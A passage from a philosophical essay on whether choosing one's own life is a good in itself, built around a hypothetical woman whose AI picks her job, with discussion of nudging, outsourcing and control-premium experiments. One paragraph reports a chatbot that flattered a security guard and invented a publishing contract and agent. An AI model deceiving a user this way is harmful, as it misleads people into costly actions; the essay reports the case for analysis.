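Putting "autonomy" on the list doesn't settle Lena's case, because the word can mean different things. Hooker says that a life contains autonomy to the extent that the person has a variety of important options, her choices reflect her value judgements, and she has thought about those judgements at least once. (He says he assumes this definition because the question is too difficult to take up.) A person would lack autonomy if someone severely narrowed her options or controlled her value judgements, but Lena's AI did neither. She had two important options, and all her choices, including the choice to delegate, reflected her values.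 Read literally, then, the definition hardly distinguishes her from the Lena who picked Rotterdam herself. A list theorist who thinks the delegating Lena has less autonomy must add that autonomy also depends on how many of her important choices a person makes herself.

### The subtraction test

Hooker and Fletcher use much the same test to find out what belongs on the list. For self-authorship, it works like this:

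1. Imagine two lives that are as alike as possible, and equal in every other good, except that one contains less self-authorship.
2. Ask whether that life is worse for the person living it. If it isn't, self-authorship is not on the list.
3. If it is worse, look for the best explanation. Self-authorship may be a good in its own right, or some other good may have gone missing along with it.

The two Lenas who work in Rotterdam are already such a pair. The test is worth running in both directions, because people often mind losing something more than they would enjoy gaining it. We can start with two women who chose Rotterdam and take the choice away from one of them, or with two women who delegated and give one of them the choice.

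Hooker judges that the life with more autonomy "seems better". He considers the objection that this life must also contain more pleasure, friendship, knowledge or achievement, and replies that people who run their own lives also miss pleasures, ruin friendships and fail at projects. Two lives could therefore differ in autonomy and be equal overall in the other goods. This is a good answer to someone who thinks such a pair is impossible, but people who compare the two lives may still not be picturing them as equal. It is hard to imagine a woman choosing her own career without also imagining her as prouder and more alert than a woman who had it chosen for her.

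Other people who use the test get different lists. *The Objective Value of Appreciating Beauty and Living Morally*, a reply to Hooker, accepts all five of his goods, including autonomy, but defends two more that he rejects. The agreement about autonomy is some evidence for including it. But careful people disagree when they apply the same test to beauty, so we shouldn't treat anyone's result for self-authorship as a measurement.

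Hooker's second test is whether we feel sympathy for people who lack something, as the sister did for the Claude Boy. He says we do feel it for people who lack autonomy, unless they have more of some other good to make up for it. If nobody pities Lena for having delegated, the reason may therefore be that her satisfying decade in Rotterdam makes up for the loss. The matched pair avoids this problem because the Lena who chose for herself has the same decade, so the Lena who delegated got nothing extra in exchange. It is still hard to feel very sorry for the Lena who delegated, but Hooker warns that a lack of sympathy can have other causes.

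### Goods that disappear along with it

Fletcher warns against counting one good twice. Knowledge, for example, seems to make people better off, but perhaps only because someone who finds out what she wanted to know has achieved something. If so, a list that already includes achievement shouldn't include knowledge as well. The same could be true of self-authorship. When we take away Lena's choice, we may also be taking away some achievement, self-respect or self-knowledge, and losing these may be why she seems worse off.

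Weighing two careers well is difficult and might count as an achievement. Hooker follows Hurka in thinking that long, difficult achievements are more significant than short, easy ones, so three weeks of honest thought about the next ten years could be worth something. We can test whether this explains our reaction by making the decision easy. Suppose Lena reads both offers over breakfast, prefers Rotterdam and accepts before lunch. She has achieved little, but the choice is as much hers as if she had spent three weeks on it. If she still seems slightly better off than the Lena who delegated, achievement doesn't explain our reaction.

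We can also adapt Hooker's argument that friendship isn't merely a kind of achievement, even though staying friends for decades with a moody and self-destructive person is an achievement. Hooker's reason is that each good does less for a person the more of it she already has. If friendship were a kind of achievement, a first friend would do little for a lonely person with many achievements, but it would do a great deal. Suppose an AI has settled every important question in a celebrated bridge-builder's life, including which bridges she should build. If self-authorship were a kind of achievement, settling one of these questions herself would add almost nothing to her life, but many people would expect it to add a lot. This is some evidence that self-authorship deserves its own place on the list, though a hedonist will suspect that these people are responding to how exhilarating they imagine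 it would feel.

Self-respect is easier to deal with. The comparison is unfair if the Lena who delegated thinks less of herself for it, so suppose she regards delegating as sensible, like hiring a good lawyer. She ought to think less of herself only if delegating was already a failing or a loss, which is what we are trying to find out.

Hooker ranks self-knowledge above knowledge of general truths about physics or biology. The Lena who chose may have discovered how much she dislikes working alone while weighing the offers, but we stipulated that the other Lena learned as much in other ways. Each also knows equally well whether she chose or delegated, so neither knows less about her own life.

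A comparison can also take away too little. Suppose we compare a woman who has a close friend with a woman who has none but gets just as much affection, company, help and joking from other people. The friendship will look nearly worthless, because we have given the second woman most of what friendship consists of. Deliberating, making up one's mind and answering for the result may likewise be parts of self-authorship rather than separate goods that accompany it. If we give the delegating Lena equivalents of all of these, we are testing only whether it matters that one woman chose and the other didn't, and that difference alone may well be worth nothing. A fair test equalises what people can easily have without choosing, such as pride and self-knowledge, but doesn't give the delegating Lena substitutes for the parts of choosing.

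### Valdman's argument for outsourcing

The philosopher Mikhail Valdman goes further than doubting the test. In *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010), he argues that there is no value in running one's own life as such. Suppose a trustworthy expert offers to manage your life according to your own values, and would do this better than you. Valdman thinks that what matters is that your life fits those values, whoever runs it. In outline:

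1. It matters that a person's life fits her deep commitments.
2. A loyal and more competent expert would make it fit them better than she could.
3. Running her life herself matters only as a way of making it fit them.
4. So she loses nothing that matters if she lets the expert run it.

Lena's AI doesn't quite match this description, because it picked the job that would satisfy her most. So suppose she cares most about doing useful work on rivers and seeing her father often. The AI knows this and notices that Rotterdam is better for both. Lena had missed this because she was so impressed by the reputation of the institute in Vienna. Her life now fits her values better than it would have if she had chosen for herself.

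This argument is harder to resist than the hedonist's. The hedonist has to say that a convincing illusion of friendship is as good as friendship, whereas Valdman's expert would find real friends for a client who wants them. McCord's worry that an AI might replace a person's standards with its own also doesn't apply, because the expert, as described, uses the client's own standards.

Step 3 needs the most support, and a defender of outsourcing can point to everything else people delegate. Hiring an accountant to do her taxes doesn't make someone's financial life worse, and hiring an architect doesn't make her less at home in her house. The defender can say that people recoil from the idea of a manager for their whole life because most managers they can picture would be incompetent or would secretly serve someone else. A loyal expert has neither fault, so anyone who still objects needs to explain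 how managing a life differs from managing a tax return.

Some people are deeply committed to running their own lives, and an expert who served such a person's values would have to hand most decisions back to her. Valdman can accept this because her life would then fit her values, but it follows that self-authorship matters only to people who care about it. If it belonged on an objective list, it would also be good for people who don't.

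A person's values may also not determine which option is better. If Vienna and Rotterdam serve Lena's commitments in different ways and neither serves them better, the expert has no basis for choosing between them. Valdman can say that it doesn't matter who decides in that case, because Lena's life will fit her values either way. Raz and Wall would answer that people make their lives their own in exactly these cases, and neither side can prove its view to the other.

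A more serious problem is that values change. Enoch mentions in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* that even people's deepest commitments aren't stable, and that some changes in them may involve a loss of autonomy. Lena had no interest in ports at 31, but ten years in Rotterdam could make her care about them a great deal. So an expert that picks her job also partly picks what she will come to value. If it serves only her current commitments, it may hold her to values she would otherwise have outgrown. But to serve her later commitments, it has to decide what they will be, because they depend on where it sends her. She could tell it what kinds of change she would welcome, but few people know this about themselves. Outsourcing therefore works best when a person's values are settled and only the means are in question, as with a pension. It works less well for jobs and partners, even if all that matters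 is that a person's life fits their own values.

### What reluctance to delegate proves

Griffin would refuse to let someone else run his life, even someone who would do it better. Defenders of self-authorship expect most people to refuse too, and take this as a sign that choosing has value in itself.

The philosopher Jukka Varelius imagines a woman, A, who has looked for years for the right husband and the right work and found neither. She knows of studies showing that people are much more satisfied with the marriages and jobs that experts choose for them, and Varelius expects her to welcome the experts' help. He then imagines that she turns it down, marries and divorces twice, comes to hate her job and starts drinking. When a friend asks whether she can find anything of value in her life, she replies that she at least brought about this disaster herself. Varelius thinks we could only take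 this as a bitter joke, whereas if autonomy were valuable in itself, it would be a serious answer.

The joke proves less than he thinks. If A had replied that at least she had learned a lot about divorce law, that would also have been a joke, but nobody would conclude from it that knowledge is worthless, only that a small good is no consolation for a ruined life. Raz could add that authorship is valuable only in the pursuit of something good, so he wouldn't expect A to take comfort in having written such a story.

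Varelius is more convincing about a second woman, B, who is happy with her fiancé and her job but could do slightly better with the experts' help. She might well refuse, but probably because she loves her fiancé or doubts that the studies apply to her. Varelius reports that when he imagines handing over his own important choices, he is reluctant because he doubts that anyone else knows enough about him. If other people refuse for the same reason, their refusal is not evidence that autonomy has value in itself.

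However, Varelius assumes for the sake of argument that making one's own decisions does not add to wellbeing, and asks whether it has some other value. Anyone who puts self-authorship on a list of objective goods rejects that assumption. His discussion removes some of the evidence for their view, but it isn't an argument that the view is false.

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2012) draws on psychological research into biases to argue that people regularly choose in ways that defeat their own goals. A man who wants a long life smokes, and a woman who dreads being poor in old age doesn't save. Conly concludes that the state may sometimes force people to do what serves their goals, for example by banning cigarettes. This is much more drastic than Valdman's proposal, in which the expert's clients are willing. Her evidence supports step 2 of the outsourcing argument, the claim that somebody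 else could run a person's life better. It also gives another reason to distrust people's reluctance to delegate, because someone who overestimates her own judgement will be reluctant even if she cares only about results. But it doesn't bear on step 3, because people can choose badly and still be better off in one respect for having chosen, and Lena's case already assumes that the AI chooses better.

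Varelius also argues that delegating need not make anyone less autonomous. A patient who agrees to an operation remains autonomous even though the surgeon decides where to cut. The comparison doesn't fit Lena's case very well, because a patient normally agrees to a particular operation, whereas what Lena did was more like telling the surgeon to perform whichever one he thought best. Varelius suggests that delegating can even make a person more autonomous, since her life then goes more the way she wants. Whether he is right depends on which of two things we mean by autonomy.

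### The father, the son and the dessert

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, distinguishes two values that people call autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the final say over what happens in one's life, and non-alienation, which is having one's life fit one's deep commitments, whoever brings that about. They usually go together because people with the final say tend to use it in line with what they care about.

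Enoch uses an example about himself to separate sovereignty, which is having the final say, from living in line with one's commitments. He is deeply committed to a diet because he wants to stay healthy, be there for the people he loves and continue his work. Then a dessert arrives and he eats it. Nobody forces him, so he has full sovereignty, but eating it conflicts with his commitments. Now suppose his son, who knows how weak-willed he is, takes the dessert away while Enoch insists on having it. Enoch's life then fits his commitments better, but he no longer has the final say.

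If autonomy were only sovereignty, Enoch would be fully autonomous when he eats the dessert. If it were only non-alienation, the son would have promoted autonomy without undermining it. Most people think something is missing in both cases, so Enoch concludes that we can't drop either value without losing part of what we mean by self-authorship. He discusses how the two are related, and whether one might reduce to the other, in *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022).

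This is also where Enoch disagrees with Valdman, who thinks that something very like sovereignty has no value. In a footnote, Enoch challenges anyone who agrees with Valdman to watch a scene from the television comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm* and still deny that the hostess's autonomy suffers.

The dessert example shows that having the final say differs from living by one's values and that people care about both, but not that a person without the final say is worse off. Enoch acknowledges that he, like many others, is assuming that being autonomous makes a life better. And the son overrules his father's protests, just as the parents in Darwall's broccoli example overrule their daughter's, so disrespect may be all that is wrong. To remove the disrespect, suppose that before dinner the father asks his son to take away any dessert that arrives, and doesn't protest when his son does so. Hardly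 anyone would think the father had lost anything. Lena, who asked the AI to decide, is more like this father than like the one who protested.

Enoch's other examples concern larger parts of a life. He thinks something important is missing from the life of a person who stumbles into a career, and from the life of a cult member who follows the leader's detailed rules exactly. But he makes an exception for people who choose their career retroactively, by endorsing it later, as Lena did. And Valdman could agree that the cult member's life lacks something, on the grounds that the member lives by the leader's values instead of his own. To decide between Enoch and Valdman, we need a case in which a person's values are entirely her own and an expert settles everything according to them.

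If Lena handed over every later decision to an AI that serves her values perfectly, and could dismiss it whenever she liked, many people would find this acceptable, if a little strange. One reason may be that she keeps a kind of final say. Varelius relies on such a right when he argues that someone who can withdraw her consent is still in control. If the arrangement were permanent, some people who didn't mind it before would be uneasy. They can't consistently say that Lena needs the right to dismiss the AI as insurance, because the AI never makes a mistake and never departs from her values, even as they change. Either they value the final say for itself, or they don't really believe the AI is perfect. Enoch would presumably give the first explanation and Valdman the second, and it is hard to think of a detail we could add to the story that would make either of them concede.

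People who find the permanent arrangement worse for Lena, and have sincerely tried to accept that the AI is perfect, have a fair reason to put self-authorship on their list. But they are reacting to a life in which somebody else makes every decision, and many of them will see no difference between the two Lenas in Rotterdam. These reactions are consistent, but they fit two views of what self-authorship contributes. On one view, each important decision a person makes for herself adds a little to her wellbeing, so Lena lost a little by delegating. On the other, people only need to make enough of their important decisions, so Lena, who has made plenty, lost nothing.

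## How much self-authorship an AI's choice takes away

We need to know how much of a decision is still Lena's when an AI is involved before we can tell whether she lost a little by delegating or has made enough important decisions for it not to matter. In his paper on nudging, Enoch suggests that people's choices often show some autonomy but rarely as much as possible.

Five questions settle most of the matter:

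1. How far does the decision shape her life?
2. How much of the choosing did the AI do?
3. Did she set the aims that the AI served?
4. Could she have refused, and can she change course later?
5. Does she understand the reasons for the choice well enough to make them her own?

The answer to the first question determines how much the other four matter. If a navigation app picks Lena's route home and explains nothing, she has made almost none of that decision herself, but the route affects only half an hour of her evening. A job affects years of her life, and a partner can affect nearly everything else, including which jobs she considers.

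The second question needs a scale, because an AI can do much of the choosing without doing all of it. The scale measures how much of the choosing the AI leaves to her.

| What the AI does | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | It tells Lena how long each employer's funding will last | 4 |
| Ranks | It lists the offers in order of predicted satisfaction | 3 |
| Recommends | It advises her to take Rotterdam | 2 |
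| Picks, subject to veto | It will accept Rotterdam on Friday unless she objects | 1 |
| Picks and acts | It accepts Rotterdam in her name | 0 |

These points are for someone who mostly goes along with the AI. If it recommends Rotterdam and Lena checks its reasons against what she knows, argues with some of them and ends up convinced, she made the decision and should get all 4 points. An open recommendation can even leave more of the decision to her than a ranking does, since she knows she is getting advice and can disagree with it. A ranking might influence her without her noticing.

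### Enoch on nudging

A nudge makes people more likely to pick a particular option by changing how the choice is set up, without removing any option or making it noticeably harder or more expensive to choose. For example, an employer might enrol new staff in a pension plan and let them opt out.

Enoch imagines that he keeps kosher and cares about it, but is weak-willed around bacon. The owner of his cafeteria knows that people tend to take food at eye level, so she puts the bacon lower down, and Enoch has something else for lunch. The bacon was within easy reach, so he had the final say (sovereignty), and his lunch fit his deep commitments (non-alienation). Yet Enoch thinks his choice was less autonomous than it would have been without the owner's help.

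Enoch argues that when the owner moves the bacon, the right connection between the diner's commitments and his lunch is missing. If the diner notices the bacon and resists it, his lunch fits his commitments because he was in control and made the right decision. If the owner has moved it, a good explanation of why he didn't take it has to mention her. Enoch compares this to a skilled archer who shoots well but hits the bullseye by luck. For instance, one gust may blow her arrow off course and another may blow it back, in which case her skill isn't why it hit the target.

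Now suppose Lena's AI leaves the decision to her but lists Rotterdam first because it predicts she will be more satisfied there. She picks Rotterdam. On Enoch's account, how much authorship she lost depends on how much the order explains her choice. If 60 out of a hundred people in her position pick Rotterdam when it comes first and 55 when it comes second, the order made the difference for about 5 of the 60, assuming it put nobody off. If the figures are 95 and 50, it made the difference for nearly half of those who picked Rotterdam when it came first. Enoch would say that people lose more autonomy in the second case because the nudge has a larger effect. Lena can't tell whether she would have picked Rotterdam anyway. Enoch notes that a nudge can deprive people of this knowledge even when they would have made the same choice without it.

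Enoch agrees that no arrangement is neutral, since some option has to come first, but he thinks the owner's intention matters. If she had put the bacon on a low shelf for no particular reason, its position would have had the same effect on him, but it would usually be a less salient part of the explanation for his choice, so he would have lost less autonomy or none. An alphabetical list would also put Rotterdam before Vienna, and it might influence just as many people. Lena doesn't seem to have more control over her life when the alphabet influences her than when the AI's forecast does. The intention seems to matter more to whether somebody treated her with respect, which is Darwall's concern. The size of the effect is the better guide to how much of the decision was hers.

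People lose less autonomy when they are told how their options are arranged. Enoch discusses a cafeteria with a sign at the door explaining that the salads are at eye level and the fries just below. He thinks its customers still lose a little autonomy, but less than they would without the sign, because their decision to eat there partly explains what they eat. Similarly, if Lena asked the AI to sort the offers by predicted satisfaction, the order is partly her own doing.

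Enoch's account seems to imply that the cafeteria should put the bacon right in front of him, so that he gets full credit for resisting it. By the same reasoning, the AI should put the best job at the bottom of the list. Enoch replies that autonomy is usually a by-product of pursuing other things, and that people shouldn't normally aim at it. Even if there is some reason to make good choices harder, other reasons can easily outweigh it.

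### Choosing before one knows what one wants

Lena knew roughly what she wanted from a job at 31, so the AI had a goal to work toward. She may not have known what she wanted when she was choosing a degree at 18. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that work on AI assistants usually assumes the user already has a goal or a life plan. People make many of their biggest decisions earlier, while they are still finding out what is worth wanting.

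Ji takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Someone opts when she knowingly makes a decision that will change her, that she often can't undo, and that leaves her thinking about the life she didn't choose. She drifts if she enters a new way of life by small steps, without noticing that she is committing herself to it. She converts, in Ji's use of the word, if something overrides her agency and pushes her into a new outlook. These terms describe only how a person enters a way of life, so, as Ji points out, someone may drift into a satisfying life or opt for a painful one.

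Suppose an AI tells Lena at 18 that hydrology would suit her. It may be able to predict whether she will finish the degree, find work and even be satisfied at 30. But the degree will help shape what satisfies her, which was already a problem for Valdman's expert. At 18 she also has no settled aims for the AI to start from, so it has to supply one, such as a good salary or a low risk of dropping out. If she accepts its suggestion and feels that she has found her calling, she is under what Ji calls the illusion of opting.

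Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry in his spare time. A chatbot praised his poems for months, claimed to have negotiated a contract worth 100,000 yuan, and told him where to meet the agent. Neither the contract nor the agent existed. He printed more than five hundred pages of the chat and took them by train to the company's office in Hangzhou. The case shows how thoroughly an AI can shape someone's hopes, but because the chatbot told him falsehoods, the case doesn't show what he would have lost by following an honest and accurate one.

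Ji proposes three duties for AI systems and the institutions that use them. They should admit what prediction can't settle (existential honesty). They should fit their guidance to people's circumstances, including how badly a mistake would hurt them (ecological rationality). And they should keep alternatives open and help people return to them if the recommended path fails (counterfactual reparation). This last duty affects whether Lena can change course. If her university lets students switch subjects after a year without losing credits, following the AI's suggestion commits her to much less.

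Ji doesn't offer a practical test for telling opting from the illusion of it, and choices made without AI may involve less authorship than they seem to. Plenty of 18-year-olds choose a degree because a friend did or a parent insisted. Someone who would have drifted anyway has little authorship to lose by listening to an AI. Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable, but objects that AI can compress a slow process of trying things out and revising one's ideas. So it would help to ask whether Lena tried anything before she accepted the AI's suggestion. If she spent a summer with a surveying team, she has some experience of her own to weigh against it.

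### Practice at choosing

The ethicist Leuenberger, in *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, shares McCord's worry that people who always let an AI find their music, career or political candidate might forget how to do it themselves. Leuenberger also thinks the AI may fix a person's identity, because it recommends what suits her as she is now, and following its recommendations keeps her that way. Someone who moves to a city that makes her unhappy might take up a new hobby because of it. If an AI that only made good matches had chosen her city, she would have avoided the unhappiness but also missed the hobby.

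Leuenberger gives no data for this, but Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, collect some evidence that people lose skills by relying on automated support. Doctors who had used it were less confident in their own diagnoses, and auditors who had worked mainly with support systems were less able to do audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. Nearly all of this evidence is about professional work. Researchers can check how well an auditor works without help because audit tasks have recognised standards, but it is much harder to check whether someone has got worse at choosing a partner. Buijsman and colleagues also point out that losing a skill isn't always a problem, since a programmer who can no longer write certain code unaided may produce better code with an AI. They think it is worse to lose control over one's decisions and values.

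The example stipulates that Lena kept her skills, and her AI didn't fix her identity. She would have picked Vienna on her own, but the AI sent her to a city where she came to care about ports. Leuenberger agrees that recommendation systems could broaden people's horizons, though she thinks existing ones don't. Her remaining argument is that people choose who they are through their actions, so blindly following an AI is a moral failure. But a person can fail morally without being worse off, so Leuenberger would need a further argument to show that Lena was.

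*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) proposes a different kind of AI in response to a dilemma. Without AI, people may have too many complicated choices to act effectively, but with it they risk living by "autocomplete for life", where the priorities that shape their lives come less and less from themselves. Koralus is especially worried about nudges tailored to each person. People can discuss and complain about a warning label that everyone sees, but if each person's AI presents the world differently, they have no shared experience to discuss. Because people partly discover their values by making decisions, an AI that helps with most of their decisions could also change the standards by which they judge its help.

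Koralus proposes an AI that prompts inquiry, as Socrates did, instead of steering people towards answers. It might ask Lena what she would miss about Vienna if the institute had no reputation. This could help her understand her reasons while leaving the decision to her. But questions can steer too. If the AI first asks her how often she wants to see her father, she will probably think about Rotterdam more favourably than if it first asks what she hopes to discover. We can apply Enoch's test to the questions as well as to the list, by asking how many people would decide differently if the AI changed the order of the questions. Inquiry also takes time, and Koralus worries that people have too many decisions to make and grants that they may need defaults for some. Lena would still have to decide which choices deserve an hour of questions, or let the AI decide that for her.

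### Delegation in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far of how often people hand such decisions to an AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model first removed conversations where that potential was negligible, such as purely technical ones, or where the user had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In the ratings for actions, a mild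 case might be someone asking whether to send a message now. In a moderate case, the user hands over some significant decisions and keeps asking what to do. In a severe one, she hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

Anthropic published a summary with approximate rates for each level:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
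| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% in software development. Users asked what to do or write and usually accepted the answer, mostly without the AI pushing them. Some asked the AI to write every message in a courtship and tell them when to send it. In a few cases the researchers found signs of actual harm. People sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

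To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues looked at a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or judgement, partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the regret users expressed. Users who had come to believe something false and apparently acted on it still gave higher ratings than average. Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether people had changed how they use Claude or different people were leaving ratings.

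We shouldn't take the exact rates too seriously. Over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of human raters' ratings, but this is a lenient test with only four levels. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that wasn't severe. The study also covers only one company's chatbot, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't see the pattern if someone asked Claude about her job on Monday, her flat on Tuesday and her boyfriend on Wednesday in separate chats.

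The study's definition also limits how far its results apply to Lena. Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that deferring to someone isn't in itself disempowering. Since Rotterdam fits Lena's values, they wouldn't count her as disempowered, although handing over a career decision might well have raised her conversation's rating. So the study gives a rough idea of how often people delegate personal decisions to an AI and what can go wrong, but it doesn't measure what they lose when the AI chooses well.

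### Scoring Lena's decision

We can now give Lena's decision a rough score from 0 to 1. She gets up to 4 points for how much of the choosing the AI left to her, and up to 2 points each for setting the aims, being able to refuse and change course, and understanding the reasons. We then divide the total by 10.

In one version she decides for herself, and the score is the same whichever job she takes. In another, the AI sends her a page of reasons for choosing Rotterdam and says it will accept on Friday unless she objects. She reads the page, finds it sensible and does nothing. The last version is the original case, in which the AI accepts the job in her name.

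| | She decides | The AI picks, she can veto | The AI picks and acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing (0–4) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Setting the aims (0–2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Refusing and changing course (0–2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Understanding the reasons (0–2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | **0.8** | **0.5** | **0.3** |

She gets both points for aims in every case, assuming she chose satisfaction as the standard. If the AI had chosen it for her, the original case would score only 0.1. She gets one point for refusing and changing course because she could always have made the decision herself and can still resign, but the job she turned down won't stay open. Even when she decides for herself, she gets only one point for understanding, because she has only a rough idea of what ten years in either city would be like. In the original case, she knows only that the AI expects her to be more satisfied.

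Someone could reasonably choose different weights. If all four questions counted equally, the scores would be about 0.75, 0.56 and 0.38. The order would stay the same, but the gap between deciding and delegating would shrink from 0.5 to just under 0.4. The scores describe a single decision, so they don't mean that Lena's whole life is 30% her own.

Counting clicks would inflate her score. Suppose the AI accepts the job and then asks her to approve thirty details, such as her start date, her flat and the colour of her bicycle. She has made 30 of the 31 decisions about her move, but the AI made the one that led to the others. If she also clicked "confirm" under its choice of job without reading the reasons, she at most passed up a chance to veto it.

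Her later contentment doesn't raise the score either. At 41 she is glad she went to Rotterdam, and she may have made the life there thoroughly her own. That counts towards the decisions she has made since, such as staying through a bad year, but it doesn't change who made the decision when she was 31. The ratings from Claude's users are a good reason to judge contentment and self-authorship separately, because people can be very pleased with a conversation in which they handed over their judgement.

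The opposite mistake is to lower Lena's score whenever an AI influenced her choice. Suppose it tells her that the institute in Vienna is about to lose its funding, and she turns Vienna down for that reason. Enoch says this isn't a loss, though his account might seem to imply one because any explanation of her choice would have to mention the AI. If someone tells him that a dish contains bacon and he leaves it, he has used the information in his own reasoning, and exactly how they told him doesn't matter. Good advice can even make a decision more Lena's own. If the AI had helped her understand what each job would be like and then left the decision to her, she would get both points for understanding, and her score would be 0.9 instead of 0.8.

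## What people give up to keep a choice in their own hands

Lena's decision scored 0.3 when the AI made it and 0.8 when she made it herself, but those scores don't measure how much the difference is worth to anyone. Economists have tried to measure that in money. They let people hand a decision to someone or something that would probably earn them more, and record how much more it has to earn before people hand the decision over. The amount people forgo to keep the decision is called the control premium.

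### Two experiments on the price of control

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet on themselves or on a partner. Each participant previewed some quiz questions that she would answer later and some that her partner would answer, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. Her questions were then paired with her partner's, and for each pair she chose whose answer would decide whether she won $20. If participants had wanted only the money, their own estimates would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of her expected earnings.

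People varied widely in how much they would pay to keep control. In an earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) studied 108 participants, mostly students in Delaware. The average premium for keeping control was between $0.62 and $1.19, depending on how cautiously the researchers estimated it. Using the cautious method, they could work out a consistent price for 69 people, of whom 18 paid to keep control, 45 paid nothing, and 6 paid to give it up.

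Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured the premium people place on deciding for themselves without asking what they believed about their own ability. Each participant could keep the right to choose a project for herself and a partner, or hand it over, and she stated how much effort the partner would have to put in before she would hand it over. At that level of effort, the two options should be equally attractive to her. The researchers then turned both options into lotteries with the same chances and sums but nothing to decide, and asked what each was worth to her. If she cared only about money, she should value the lotteries equally. Most participants put a higher value on the lottery that corresponded to handing over the decision, so they had been demanding something extra to give it up.

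### Separating control from overconfidence

The experiment most like Lena's case used a computer algorithm as the adviser, and participants knew how accurate it was. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) analysed the decisions of 50 people in London. On each of 120 trials, participants had to pick the winner from two coloured shapes. A correct pick earned them £10 on half the trials and saved them from losing £10 on the other half. They could also let the algorithm pick, after seeing how often it was right and what its fee was. They had practised beforehand and been told to look for a rule, if there was one, but the winners were random, so they could do no better than chance.

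Handing over the choice would have paid on half the trials, but participants did it on only 29%. On the trials with money to win, they kept the choice 47% of the time when handing it over would have paid more. They handed it over only 5% of the time when keeping it would have paid more.

Some of this could be overconfidence. To see how the researchers separated it from the value of control, take an imaginary participant called Ruth.

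1. Ruth is right half the time, so with £10 to win, her own pick is worth £5 on average. If she knew this and cared only about money, she would hand over whenever the algorithm's pick was worth more than £5 after its fee.
2. The researchers look for the point at which she is equally likely to keep the choice or hand it over. Suppose that happens when the algorithm's pick is worth £8. She seems to be forgoing £3 to choose for herself.
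3. They ask how often she thinks she is right. She says 60%, so she believes her own pick is worth £6. Overconfidence accounts for £1 of the £3.
4. The remaining £2 is her control premium. By her own reckoning, she gives up £2 on average to make the pick herself.

Participants switched at £8.15 on average, £3.15 later than someone who only wanted the money would have. Adjusting for what they believed about themselves reduced this premium to £2.50. On trials where they could lose money, the premium was £3.53. The researchers also measured each person's attitude to risk with separate gambles and adjusted for it.

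The researchers asked for a single overall estimate at the end, but someone who thinks she is right 57% of the time may still have a strong hunch about one particular pair of shapes. Owens and colleagues guarded against this better by asking about every question separately, before anyone knew about the bets, and they found a much smaller premium.

### When the delegate is an AI

People often keep choices for themselves even when they know an AI would choose better, though they are apparently more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) offered the same participants a human agent and an AI agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that reluctance to use algorithms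 may come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to decide for oneself. Lenders in *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) were also more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, who found that people kept authority at a cost to themselves and suggested that people dislike being overruled. Perhaps people mind an AI less because it seems less like a rival who might overrule them. If so, part of the premium is for independence from other people's wills, which is one of Raz's conditions for autonomy, and only the rest is for making the choice oneself. Lena might then mind less if an AI chose her job than if an uncle did.

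Lenders in the lending experiment also had a financial reason not to delegate. Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision, especially to an algorithm, and said this was because the lender had made little effort. A man who learns that his wife let an AI choose her husband might react the same way. So people may be reluctant to delegate such choices partly because of how they expect others to respond.

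People are more willing to delegate when they keep a veto. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants sold goods in a simulated market. Some could let an algorithm set their prices, and others could take its recommendations and override them. Delegation rates ranged from 45% to 86% and were significantly higher with the override. But a veto is useful to anyone who suspects the algorithm will sometimes be wrong, so the difference doesn't measure how much people value control for its own sake.

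*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could have some small effect on the prediction. If a small effect is enough, they may want much less than self-authorship. An AI could give Lena that much by choosing her job and leaving her a minor choice, such as the colour of her bicycle.

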